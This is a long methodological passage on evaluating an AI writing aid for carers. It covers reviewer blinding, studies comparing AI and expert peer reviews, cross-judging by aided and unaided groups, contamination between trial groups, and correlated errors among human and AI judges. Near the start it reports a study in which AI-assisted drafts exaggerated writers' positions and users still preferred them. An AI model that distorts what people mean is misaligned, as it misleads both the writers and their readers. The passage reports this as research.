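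Changing the AI worked better, though instructing it to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. The researchers then trained two models on the blinded readers' ratings and used them to pick, from several AI drafts, the one predicted to distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also cut the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the chosen drafts also made them sound less confident and less clear. A developer who chose between the two systems by user approval would have kept the one that misrepresented writers more.

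Two follow-up studies examined whether these impressions affect what readers do. In the first, 802 readers could send part of a 20p stake to a paragraph's author, on the understanding that the author would receive triple what they sent and could return some of it. Readers sent 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the second, 7,996 readers gave their opinions before and after reading, and AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the writer's side on a 100-point scale.

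Both effects were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions most. There, readers sent 2.49p more and moved 2.87 points further. Where AI had changed impressions least, they sent 0.58p more, with no significant difference in how far they moved. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself drives the effects. That is plausible, but their measure of distortion averages over 20 scales, including clarity and informativeness. The paragraphs that score highest on it are therefore partly those in which AI most improved weak writing, and better writing would persuade people too.

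Röttger and colleagues do not report asking readers to guess which paragraphs involved AI, so nobody can calculate a blinding index for the study. Some readers may have recognised the AI versions.

### Recognising AI by its style

Some readers can recognize AI writing by its style even when the labels are removed. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to sort human-written articles from AI-written ones with the same titles. Four people who did not use AI for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also labelled about half of the human ones as AI, which is little better than chance. Five people who often used AI for writing caught 92.7% and mislabelled about 3% of the human articles. As blinding indices, the non-users' results are 0.13 for AI articles and just below zero for human ones, while the frequent users' results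 are 0.85 and over 0.9.

The frequent users judged 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. They looked for overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structures, and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed less obvious signs, such as AI models varying "says" with "notes" and "explains" where human journalists keep repeating "says".

These five people are not typical AI users, because Russell and colleagues recruited four of them for resembling the first, who had done almost perfectly. The articles were also written entirely by AI models from 2024. A carer who talks to an aid and then writes her own page will leave fewer traces, unless she pastes in its sentences. But she may keep its structure, with several parallel options and a list of next steps, and a reviewer who uses chatbots every day might recognise that.

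Reviewers recruited because they rarely use AI would recognise fewer aided pages, but they may still act on wrong guesses. The non-users in the experiment rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average, and they tended to take fancy words or a neutral tone as signs of AI. A reviewer who dislikes AI and thinks this way would mark down a retired solicitor who writes formally and had no help.

An evaluator could instead have every page rewritten in a single style. If an AI model does the rewriting, it may give the unaided carers some of the help they were supposed to go without, which would shrink the difference the evaluator wants to measure. When Röttger and colleagues gave the models a writer's complete paragraph and asked only for a rewrite, readers' ratings still moved by an average of 4.8 points across 20 scales. Rewriting may also fail to hide the AI-written pages, since the frequent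 users in the sorting experiment did just as well when the AI articles went through an extra round of paraphrasing. A human editor avoids these problems but costs more, and removes any real gain in clarity that the aid produced.

The evaluator could also extract the claims and decisions from each page and show reviewers only those. A page might become "Mum stays at home; a carer comes four mornings a week; the reason is her falls at night". A reviewer can easily see from this that morning visits will not prevent falls at night, which a well-written page might have hidden. But the extract leaves out how much weight the writer gave each consideration, and whoever makes it must decide what counts as a claim.

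Judging separate claims also takes a long time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 research papers, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. This gave a more detailed result than an overall preference would have. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

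### Reviewers who like AI prose

Even perfect blinding doesn't change the reviewer's standards. A social worker who has come to like the way chatbots write will reward that style even in pages she believes a person wrote alone. The blinding index doesn't measure this preference. If she can't tell which pages involved AI, the index is zero, but she may still prefer those pages every time.

Blinding can move the result further from the truth. Suppose the aid really improves pages by 0.3 points, the reviewers' taste for AI prose adds 0.8, and their distrust of anything labelled as AI subtracts 0.5. With the labels showing, the aided pages lead by 0.6. Hiding the labels removes only the distrust, so the lead grows to 1.1. The evaluator should still blind the reviewers, because nobody can count on two biases cancelling out. But much of the lead among blinded reviewers may come from their taste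 for AI prose.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) is a test case for this. King and Worthington collected 134 expert reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside academics to comment on papers before their authors submit them to a journal. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same manuscripts. The AI reviews won by a wide margin, but how much we can learn about human standards from this result depends on who judged the reviews.

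Another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did most of the judging. It compared the two reviews of each manuscript in both orders, and a review won only if the model preferred it both times. The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner. The human judges were three former editors of leading journals. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that each editor compared ten randomly chosen pairs on a web page that hid the source. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) adds that the editors did not know that one review in each pair came from an AI model.

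The editors rated the reviews without reading the manuscripts, as EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out. They could tell whether a criticism sounded specific and useful, but usually not whether it was true.

*人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time and with each other only 80% of the time. This is less striking than it sounds, because GPT-5.5 almost always chose the AI review, so the 87% just reflects that the editors chose it 26 times out of 30. Two editors who each chose the AI review 87% of the time, with no shared view of the individual pairs, would agree about 77% of the time by chance (0.87² + 0.13²). The editors shared a general preference for the AI reviews but hardly agreed about which expert reviews were the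 exceptions.

A taste for AI prose could explain a preference like this. To check, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite the expert reviews in its own style while keeping their arguments. The rewritten reviews still won no comparisons, and 新智元 reports that their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10. The AI reviews also won all 44 comparisons in which the two reviews were similar in length. So neither style nor length seems to explain GPT-5.5's verdicts. But the editors did not judge the rewritten reviews, and their preferences might have changed if they had.

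A reviewer can also absorb a standard about content, such as the idea that a good review comments on everything. The experts averaged only 2.95 out of 10 for their comments on figures and tables, partly because many of them made none, while the AI reviews averaged 7.57. Whether this is a serious fault depends on what a review is for. RapidPeer had asked its reviewers to be comprehensive, so it was fair to reward broad coverage here, but an editor who mainly wants to know whether a paper has a fatal flaw might care little about its charts. The standard may also have come from AI before the judging began. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays the criticism that an AI model had generated the categories for the comparison, and that nobody had checked them against categories that people drew up independently.

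Comparing the reviews with the manuscripts gives better evidence that the AI reviews had a real advantage. King and Worthington had a model check individual claims in the reviews, without information about their source, and count a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it. Opinions of a reviewer's prose don't affect this measure. For example, a complaint that a paper has no robustness checks is wrong if section 5 describes them. The model marked 152 of 956 checks on the experts' claims as errors (15.9%), against 57 of 1,039 for the AI reviews (5.5%). People rechecked 90 of these verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly faulted the AI review.

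But this accuracy can explain little of the editors' preference, because the editors had no manuscripts to check the claims against. They may have valued thorough reviews for decades or come to expect the kind of thoroughness that chatbots provide, and their 30 choices would look the same either way. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews, which would have tested the reviews' usefulness without relying on the editors' taste.

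## Having aided and unaided people judge each other's work

Even a fully blinded panel of reviewers gives a single verdict that partly reflects the panel's taste. Cross-judging compares the verdicts of two groups of judges. The 200 carers already form two suitable groups, because the 100 who worked with the aid were chosen at random. If each group rates pages from both groups, and few carers drop out, any difference between the verdicts that is too large to be chance comes from the aid's effect on the judges.

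Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't would be weaker evidence, because a liking for AI writing could be either a result of using AI or a reason for using it. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), frequent AI users rated the logic of AI writing 3.69 on average and occasional users rated it 3.49, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people who used AI writing tools daily or weekly trusted AI text more than people who had never used them, although past use explained only about 1% of the variation in trust.

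Each carer could read ten pages, five from each group. The evaluator would prepare and shuffle them as for outside reviewers. Nobody reads their own page or a friend's, since pride or loyalty would look like a preference for their own group's work. The aided carers also have to judge without the aid, because using it then would add to the effect of whatever they had already learned from it.

### What goes into a rating

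The simplest model of a rating has five parts:

rating = baseline + judge-group severity + work-group quality + interaction + noise.

The baseline is the average rating that unaided judges give unaided pages. Severity is how much higher or lower aided judges rate those pages. Quality is how much higher unaided judges rate aided pages than unaided ones. The interaction is any extra rating that aided judges give aided pages, beyond severity and quality. Noise is anything particular to one judge reading one page.

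Suppose the carers rate pages from 0 to 100, with these averages:

| Judges | Aided pages | Unaided pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aided | 72 | 60 | 12 |
| Unaided | 64 | 62 | 2 |

Own-side preference is the aided judges' gap minus the unaided judges' gap:

(72 − 60) − (64 − 62) = 12 − 2 = 10.

The baseline is 62, severity is −2 and quality is 2, so without an interaction the aided judges would have given the aided pages 62. They gave them 72, so the interaction in the model is 10.

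Subtracting one gap from the other keeps two things from distorting the comparison. If the aided judges were five points harsher about everything, both of their averages would fall by five and their gap would stay at 12. If the aided pages had another merit that both groups valued equally, both gaps would grow by the same amount. In either case, own-side preference would still be 10.

Statistical software can mislead here because the effect it reports for the aid depends on how the analyst codes the judges. If unaided judges are coded 0 and aided judges 1, the reported effect is 2. Swapping the codes gives 12, and using −0.5 and 0.5 gives 7, the average of the two gaps. A reader's comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes a published study of hospital safety whose results were misread in this way.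 The study reported that leadership mattered everywhere and mattered more in small hospitals, but its figures showed an effect only in the small ones. Publishing all four averages is safer.

Own-side preference can also appear when two groups agree about every page but use the scale differently. If the unaided judges spread their ratings half as widely, a gap of 12 among the aided judges would be 6 among the unaided, and own-side preference would be 6 without any difference in standards. Asking judges to choose the better of two pages avoids this. Chakrabarty and colleagues used such choices to compare human and AI prose, and their statistical model had the same structure, with terms for the type of writer, the group of readers and the interaction between them. Their general and MFA-trained readers already differed in training and taste, so an interaction appeared without any aid changing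 anyone's standard. The carers' evaluator can attribute an interaction to the aid only with random assignment.

Even then, the aid may have affected the judges' choices without changing their standards. Carers who spent an hour with it may recognise its style in other people's pages and favour those pages because they enjoyed using it. The evaluator should therefore calculate the blinding index separately for aided and unaided judges. If only the aided judges can tell which pages were written with the aid, recognition may explain part of the own-side preference.

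### Reading the pattern of gaps

The same own-side preference can come from very different verdicts, so the two gaps need reading together:

| Pattern | Aided judges' gap | Unaided judges' gap | Own-side preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups favour aided pages | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Both groups favour unaided pages | −7 | −8 | 1 |
| Each group favours its own | 6 | −4 | 10 |
| The worked example | 12 | 2 | 10 |

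When both groups favour the aided pages by similar amounts, the aid has probably improved the pages by a standard the carers held before they used it. Self-ratification cannot explain the unaided judges' preference, because they had no session with the aid that could have changed their minds. This reasoning fails if they had picked up the aid's standards elsewhere.

If both groups prefer the unaided pages, the aid has probably made the pages worse. The aided judges' preference is especially informative because, if the aid had influenced their standards, we would expect them to favour aided work. If these same judges had rated their own reasoning highly, a changed standard would be a poor explanation, since they mark down other people's aided pages by their current standard. They may instead be attached to what they wrote.

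When each group favours its own work, the aid has changed what its users look for. Perhaps the aided judges reward pages that plan for the carer falling ill, while the unaided judges reward pages that record what the parent said when asked. The aid may have led its users to notice a real omission or to overlook one. The four average scores would be the same either way, so finding out which standard is better takes other evidence. Averaging the two groups' results would hide the disagreement, since gaps of 6 and −4 average to 1.

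The worked example is a milder case, in which both groups favour the aided pages. The unaided judges' two-point margin is the better guide to whether people who haven't used the aid would see an improvement. Only people who have used the aid see the other ten points.

Own-side preference can also be negative. Aided judges who have seen the same tidy list of options many times may tire of it and mark it down more than unaided judges do.

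### How own-side preference disappears

So far the unaided judges have kept their old standard. Now let a share c of them adopt the aided standard, perhaps by using similar AI systems at home. These judges have a gap of 12 and the rest still have a gap of 2, so the unaided group's average gap is

12c + 2(1 − c) = 2 + 10c,

and own-side preference is

12 − (2 + 10c) = 10(1 − c).

| Share c with the aided standard | Aided judges' gap | Unaided judges' gap | Own-side preference |
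|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

At c = 0.8 the gaps are 12 and 10. The two groups seem to agree because contamination is nearly complete. When c was 0, the unaided judges preferred the same pages by only two points. An evaluator who didn't know c would see both groups judge the aided pages much better, which is the most favourable pattern an aid can get.

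The formula gives the same averages if every unaided judge has moved 80% of the way to the aided standard. In the earlier case, the unaided judges instead split into a large cluster with gaps near 12 and a small one with gaps near 2. That split would be hard to see with ten pages per judge, because the random error in one judge's gap is about as large as the ten points between the clusters.

The aided judges may not all hold the aided standard either. If a share a of them do, own-side preference is 10(a − c). It measures how much more common the standard is among aided judges than among unaided ones, not how common it is overall. An own-side preference near zero may mean that the aid changed nobody's standards, that both groups had adopted its standards before the study began, or that the study was too small to detect a difference.

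### How many ratings it takes

Own-side preference is harder to estimate than an ordinary gap because it combines four averages, each with its own error. Suppose each cell of the two-by-two table has 100 independent ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each average then has a variance of 20²/100 = 4. The four variances add up to 16, so the standard error of own-side preference is 4. The standard error of the average gap, which pools both groups of judges, is 2.

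A standard deviation of 20 is realistic, or slightly low. When Röttger and colleagues asked readers to rate how confident writers seemed on a scale from 0 to 100, the ratings had a standard deviation of 24.1 for people's own paragraphs and 20.5 for AI-assisted ones.

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a standard deviation of 20, the number of ratings needed in each cell is therefore

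n = 4 × 20² × (2.8 ÷ own-side preference)².

Detecting a 10-point preference takes about 126 ratings per cell, or roughly 500 in all. Detecting a 2-point preference takes about 3,100 per cell, or more than 12,000 in all. If the standard deviation were 24, detecting even a 10-point preference would take about 180 ratings per cell.

If the true preference is 2 points, an evaluator with only 100 ratings per cell would get a significant result about 8% of the time. That result would also be badly wrong, because with a standard error of 4 points, an estimate has to reach about 7.8 points to be significant, nearly four times the true preference.

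Published rules of thumb for how much more data an interaction needs than an average effect differ because they assume interactions of different sizes. Gelman's factor of 16 applies to an interaction half the size of the average effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a factor of about four, which is right when the two are equal. In the worked example, own-side preference (10) is larger than the average gap (7), so detecting own-side preference takes only about twice as many ratings. At c = 0.8, the average gap has grown to 11 and own-side preference has shrunk to 2, so detecting own-side preference takes about 120 times as many. As contamination spreads, a study of fixed size therefore becomes more likely to find that people prefer aided work and less likely to find that the preference depends on who is judging.

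The same guidelines recommend a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims about AI. At that threshold, detecting a 10-point preference would require about 213 ratings per cell instead of 126.

The evaluator has to test the difference between the two groups' gaps directly. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against the common shortcut of inferring an interaction because one effect is significant and the other isn't. With 100 ratings per cell, each group's gap has a standard error of 2.8, so a gap of 6 among aided judges would be significant and a gap of 5 among unaided judges would not. A careless report might say that only people who had used the aid preferred its work. But the own-side preference, which is the difference between the gaps, is 1, with a standard error of 4.

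### When each judge rates many pages

The calculation above treats every rating as independent, which would need a new judge and a new page for each one. The carers' evaluator has 200 judges and 200 pages, and will want each judge to read several pages.

Some of the resulting dependence is harmless. A severe judge who reads both kinds of page lowers both averages equally, so the gap between them stays the same. But judges also differ in how much they favour aided pages, which does affect the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the judges' true gaps vary with a standard deviation of 10. If five judges from each group read all 200 pages, each cell has 500 ratings, and the formula for independent ratings gives a standard error of 1.8. The variation between judges alone makes it √(10²/5 + 10²/5), or 6.3. Judged against the smaller figure, an own-side preference of 10 would look overwhelming,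 when it could easily be due to the luck of which ten carers did the judging.

Differences between pages cause the same problem, because some pages appeal to aided judges more than other pages do for reasons unrelated to the aid. If that appeal also has a standard deviation of 10, and all 200 carers read the same ten aided and ten unaided pages, the standard error cannot fall below 4.5 however many more judges the evaluator recruits.

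The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which adds a separate adjustment for each judge and each page to the five-part model and estimates how widely those adjustments vary. Here it should also let judges differ in their gaps and pages differ in how they appeal to the two groups. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that the pages should be included because the experimenter could have picked other items of the same kind and wants the conclusion to hold for those too. A model that ignores this produces more false positives as the number of judges grows, until in the extreme nearly every result is a false positive.

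The model avoids understating the uncertainty but cannot reduce it, so the evaluator should also spread the ratings over as many judges and pages as possible. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated studies with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, and found that statistical power dropped sharply when only a few people made those judgements. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the most common design at a leading language-technology conference had three raters and 100 items. With the typical amount of variation, that design could reliably detect only differences of at least about a fifth of the scale, which would be 20 points here.

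Röttger and colleagues spread their ratings widely by giving each reader only ten paragraphs, and the carers' evaluator can do the same. If each of the 200 reads ten pages, each page gets five aided and five unaided judges, and each cell has 500 ratings. With the variation assumed above and remaining noise of 15 points per rating,

standard error = √(2 × 10²/100 + 2 × 10²/100 + 4 × 15²/500) = 2.4.

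The first term comes from the judges, the second from the pages and the third from the noise. This study would take each carer an hour of reading and have an 80% chance of detecting an own-side preference of about 7 points. It would probably detect the original 10-point preference but almost certainly miss the 2-point preference left at c = 0.8.

### Spillover between the groups

Medical researchers have long had to deal with comparison groups that get hold of the treatment. In *Contamination in trials*, Torgerson (2001) gives the example of a diet trial in which people in the control group might hear about the new diet and adopt it. The measured effect then shrinks, and researchers may dismiss a diet that works.

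AI aids are unusually likely to influence the unaided group too. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance. One pointed out that a patient in a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug, whereas someone with an internet connection can easily find a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues call such direct access "contamination" and influence through other people "spillover", as when an aided carer tells an unaided friend what to consider. Either can pass a standard from one group of judges to the other.

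Cross-judging results depend on whether the aid influences the unaided carers' pages or their standards. Suppose a share s of the "unaided" pages were really written with the aid, while the unaided judges kept their old standard. The two kinds of page would be more alike, so the gaps would shrink to 12(1 − s) and 2(1 − s), and own-side preference would be 10(1 − s). At s = 0.8, the gaps would be 2.4 and 0.4, and own-side preference would be 2 points. If 80% of the unaided judges adopted the aided standard instead, own-side preference would also be 2 points, but the gaps would be 12 and 10. Spillover into the pages hides the aid's effect, as in the diet trial, but spillover into the standards makes the aid look better, so an evaluator cannot assume that spillover makes the estimate conservative.

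Few trials measure their spillover. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covered 234 articles on mental health trials, of which 23 reported how many control participants had received the treatment. The median was 13%, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 5% to 33%. If 13% of the unaided carers adopted the aided standard, own-side preference would fall only from 10 to 8.7. These trials date from 2000 to 2015 and tested treatments that usually required a professional, so the figure for a popular AI aid could be much higher.

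Torgerson argues that the best answer to moderate spillover is often a larger sample. If a share c of the control group gets the full treatment, the measured effect is multiplied by 1 − c, and the sample has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − c)². At 30% spillover, the sample roughly doubles, from 116 people to 236 in Torgerson's example. At 80%, it grows by a factor of 25, which is how the 126 ratings per cell became about 3,100. A larger sample restores the chance of detecting own-side preference, but the measured preference is still too small. With c = 0.3, the evaluator would measure an own-side preference of 7 and an unaided judges' gap of 5, and adding judges would make those wrong figures more precise without correcting them.

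An evaluator can in theory correct for this by dividing the estimate by the difference in uptake between the groups, much like the calculation for the ICML ban. *Contamination in trials of educational interventions* found in simulations that this kind of correction gave less biased results than the standard analyses. For the carers, dividing 7 by 0.7 gives back the original 10. But the evaluator would need to know how many unaided judges had adopted the aid's standard, and a record of who used a chatbot does not show that. The correction also increases the standard error. At c = 0.8, with 100 independent ratings per cell, it turns an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 4 into an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 20.

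### Randomising sites and staggering access

The other classic remedy is cluster randomisation, in which whole groups are randomly assigned instead of individuals. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises matching the unit of randomisation to the way participants influence each other. A trial from before the chatbot era, *Evaluation of a decision aid for prenatal testing of fetal abnormalities*, randomised family doctors because women who received the aid might have shared it with women who were supposed to go without. The carers' evaluator could recruit 20 local support groups of ten carers each and give the aid to ten of the groups, chosen at random. Carers who meet every week would then either all have the aid or all lack it, so the aided and unaided judges would seldom talk to each other.

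This reduces precision, because members of one support group tend to resemble each other. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members. With ten members and a correlation of 0.03, the sample grows by 27%. With 50 members and a correlation of 0.02, it roughly doubles. Torgerson concludes that cluster randomisation needs fewer participants than individual randomisation only when spillover exceeds about 30%. That rule concerns sample size, so an evaluator who needs an accurate estimate of the unaided judges' gap has reason to randomise sites at lower levels of spillover too.

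Cluster randomisation can also introduce a new bias, because people often decide whether to join after they know which treatment their site will get. Torgerson describes a trial of counselling against heart disease that recruited nearly twice as many people at the control sites as at the counselling sites, where those who joined were less likely to smoke. In the carers' case, people who like AI might join more readily at sites with the aid. The aided judges would then favour AI-style pages even if the aid had changed nobody's mind. The evaluator can prevent this by enrolling everyone before announcing which sites get the aid.

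If every site will eventually get the aid, the evaluator can stagger access. All 20 support groups start without it, and each month five more, chosen at random, get it. The groups still waiting supply unaided judges until the last five switch. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called such phased roll-outs underused, since companies often release products in stages anyway. The evaluator should compare aided and unaided judges within the same month, because AI use outside the study may grow over time. For trials that phase in two treatments, *Power Analysis for Stepped Wedge Trials with Two Treatments* (2020) compared four sequences and found that one had by far the most power to detect an interaction, so the carers' evaluator should simulate a few schedules before fixing the dates.

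Both designs need people the aid has not reached, and such people are becoming harder to find and keep. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which 57 software developers submitted tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. METR judged the results unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part rather than work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed also withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed to these problems.

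How such refusals affect cross-judging depends on when they happen. If keen AI users decline before random assignment, both groups lose them equally, so the comparison stays fair but covers fewer kinds of people. If they quit when they learn they are in the unaided group, the judges left in that group like AI less than the aided judges do, and own-side preference grows even if the aid changed nobody's standard.

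Once everyone has the aid, neither design can fix the comparison. A support group may lack the study's copy even though its members talk to the same AI system at home. Assigning whole sites then separates people who already share a standard, and c is close to 1 at every site. Staggering fails too, because every site already has the aid. The evaluator could remove the aid from some sites at random, but that would measure the effect of losing access, and people who have absorbed a standard keep it after the aid is gone.

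Cross-judging could still detect an own-side preference when a new aid teaches a standard that ordinary chatbots do not, since the preference depends on how much more common the standard is among the aid's users than among everyone else. The best time to run it is before the aid is released, while the evaluator still controls who has used it.

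## Counting how many independent opinions a panel holds

When evaluators can no longer find people the aid has not reached, they may recruit more reviewers to compensate. How much this helps depends on what the reviewers have in common.

Suppose 100 reviewers rate a page that deserves 60 out of 100. Part of each reviewer's error is personal, such as a bad mood or a skipped line. The reviewers may also share an error about this page. For example, its confident tone may lead them all to overlook that morning visits won't prevent falls at night. If they share such errors on many pages, their errors are correlated. The whole panel may also have a constant bias, such as giving every aided page 5 extra points because they all like how such pages look.

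Reviewers agree when they give the same page similar ratings, whether because they all see its merits or because they all make the same mistake. Agreement is different from both correlated errors and a constant tilt.

### Agreement without accuracy

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose half of the carers' plans are safe, and two social workers each sort them correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the plans. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.64. Two other reviewers ignore safety and call a plan safe if it has a table of options, which half of the plans do. Each misreads 10% of the plans, also independently, so they too agree 82% of the time and have a kappa of 0.64. But if tables are equally common in safe and unsafe plans, these reviewers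 are right only half the time. Kappa is the same for both pairs because it is calculated only from the reviewers' answers, without reference to the correct ones.

A shared preference can even lower kappa, because the formula counts the agreement it produces as chance. The journal editors who compared King and Worthington's expert and AI reviews shared a strong preference for the AI reviews, but their kappa was only about 0.1.

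Asking people the same question twice doesn't solve this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss raters who judge whether an AI model's answers are "helpful". A rater who always takes this to mean "informative" will look very reliable on a repeat test, but won't be measuring what the researchers intended. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check what ratings measure before deciding how to combine them.

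Unanimity has the same weakness, because an evaluator can't tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one by the votes alone, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. They also show that good panels are often divided. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases, so an evaluator has no reason to press reviewers for a consensus.

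### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for large panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states in modern form. The theorem concerns a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right does not change the chance that another is. The chance that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

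Keeping voters apart does not make them independent in this sense. Jurors who vote in secret and never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts and sat in the same hot room. If one juror is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. Reviewers of the carers' pages all read the same page, and they may also share professional training or years of using the same chatbot.

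The theorem also applies only if the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the panel. Whether a plan leaves a frail parent alone at night is such a question. But if "well reasoned" only means whatever reviewers currently approve of, the panel cannot be wrong about whether a plan is well reasoned, and adding members cannot make its judgment more reliable.

### The effective number of reviewers

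How much does a panel lose when its members' errors are correlated? Let n reviewers rate one page, each with an error of variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The variance of their average adds up n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each, and divides by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] ÷ n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The average of m fully independent reviewers has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reviewers:

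effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Error correlation r | 10 reviewers | 100 reviewers | 1,000 reviewers | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters and reports an average of 0.77 between three AI models. Even at a correlation of 0.1, expanding a panel from 100 reviewers to 1,000 adds the equivalent of less than one independent reviewer. If 100 reviewers passed on what those models told them, they would be worth little more than one independent reviewer.

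Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. Over 1,000 items, the average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected with independent errors. Some of these errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

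Panels of ten people had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the three datasets that Kohli used, about twice that of the models. The comparison favours people, though, because the human majority defined the right answer and so could hardly be wrong.

A panel can have a high effective number and still be inaccurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared AI judges on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Five small models, each with two prompts, formed a panel of ten worth 3.75 independent judges. Its majority was right only 60% of the time, counting ties as errors. Three leading models from different companies were worth 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right 93% of the time. The effective number measures how much a panel gains from averaging, and averaging helps little if the individual judges are poor.

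Hossain and colleagues also found that when only some of the judges share a fault, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. An evaluator might therefore be reassured by a low correlation even though a large minority of the panel has absorbed the aid's standards.

Ignoring the correlation can also make a weak result look stronger than it is. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one set of answers was significantly better when every vote counted as a separate observation, but not when each pair of answers counted once. Estimating r requires some pages with known right answers, because otherwise the correlation between ratings mixes shared errors with a shared perception of real quality.

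### A floor that more voters cannot lower

The effective number describes how precise a panel's average is. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows what correlated errors do to the chance that a majority is wrong. Aksu assumes that voters are independent once we hold fixed everything they have in common, such as their training and the case in front of them. These shared causes determine each voter's chance of being right, which may be high on some cases and low on others. As the panel grows, the share of correct votes on a case settles at that chance. The majority therefore ends up right if the chance is above one half and wrong if it is below:

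error of a very large panel = probability that shared causes push each voter's accuracy below one half.

Suppose reviewers judge whether each plan is safe, and are right 75% of the time on average. In one set of plans, half are easy, with 90% of reviewers right, and half are hard, with 60% right. In another set, a tenth are misleading because they present the options so neatly that only 30% of reviewers notice the danger. On the remaining plans, 80% of reviewers are right. Both sets have the same average accuracy and error correlation (0.12).

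| Reviewers | Majority error if independent | Easy and hard plans | A tenth misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 19.0% | 17.2% |
| 11 | 3.4% | 12.3% | 10.3% |
| 101 | under 0.001% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1,001 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 10.0% |

Hard plans require more reviewers, but the majority gets them right if the panel is large enough. Adding reviewers can't lower the 10% error that misleading plans leave. Since r is 0.12 in both sets, the evaluator can't use the effective number to tell these situations apart.

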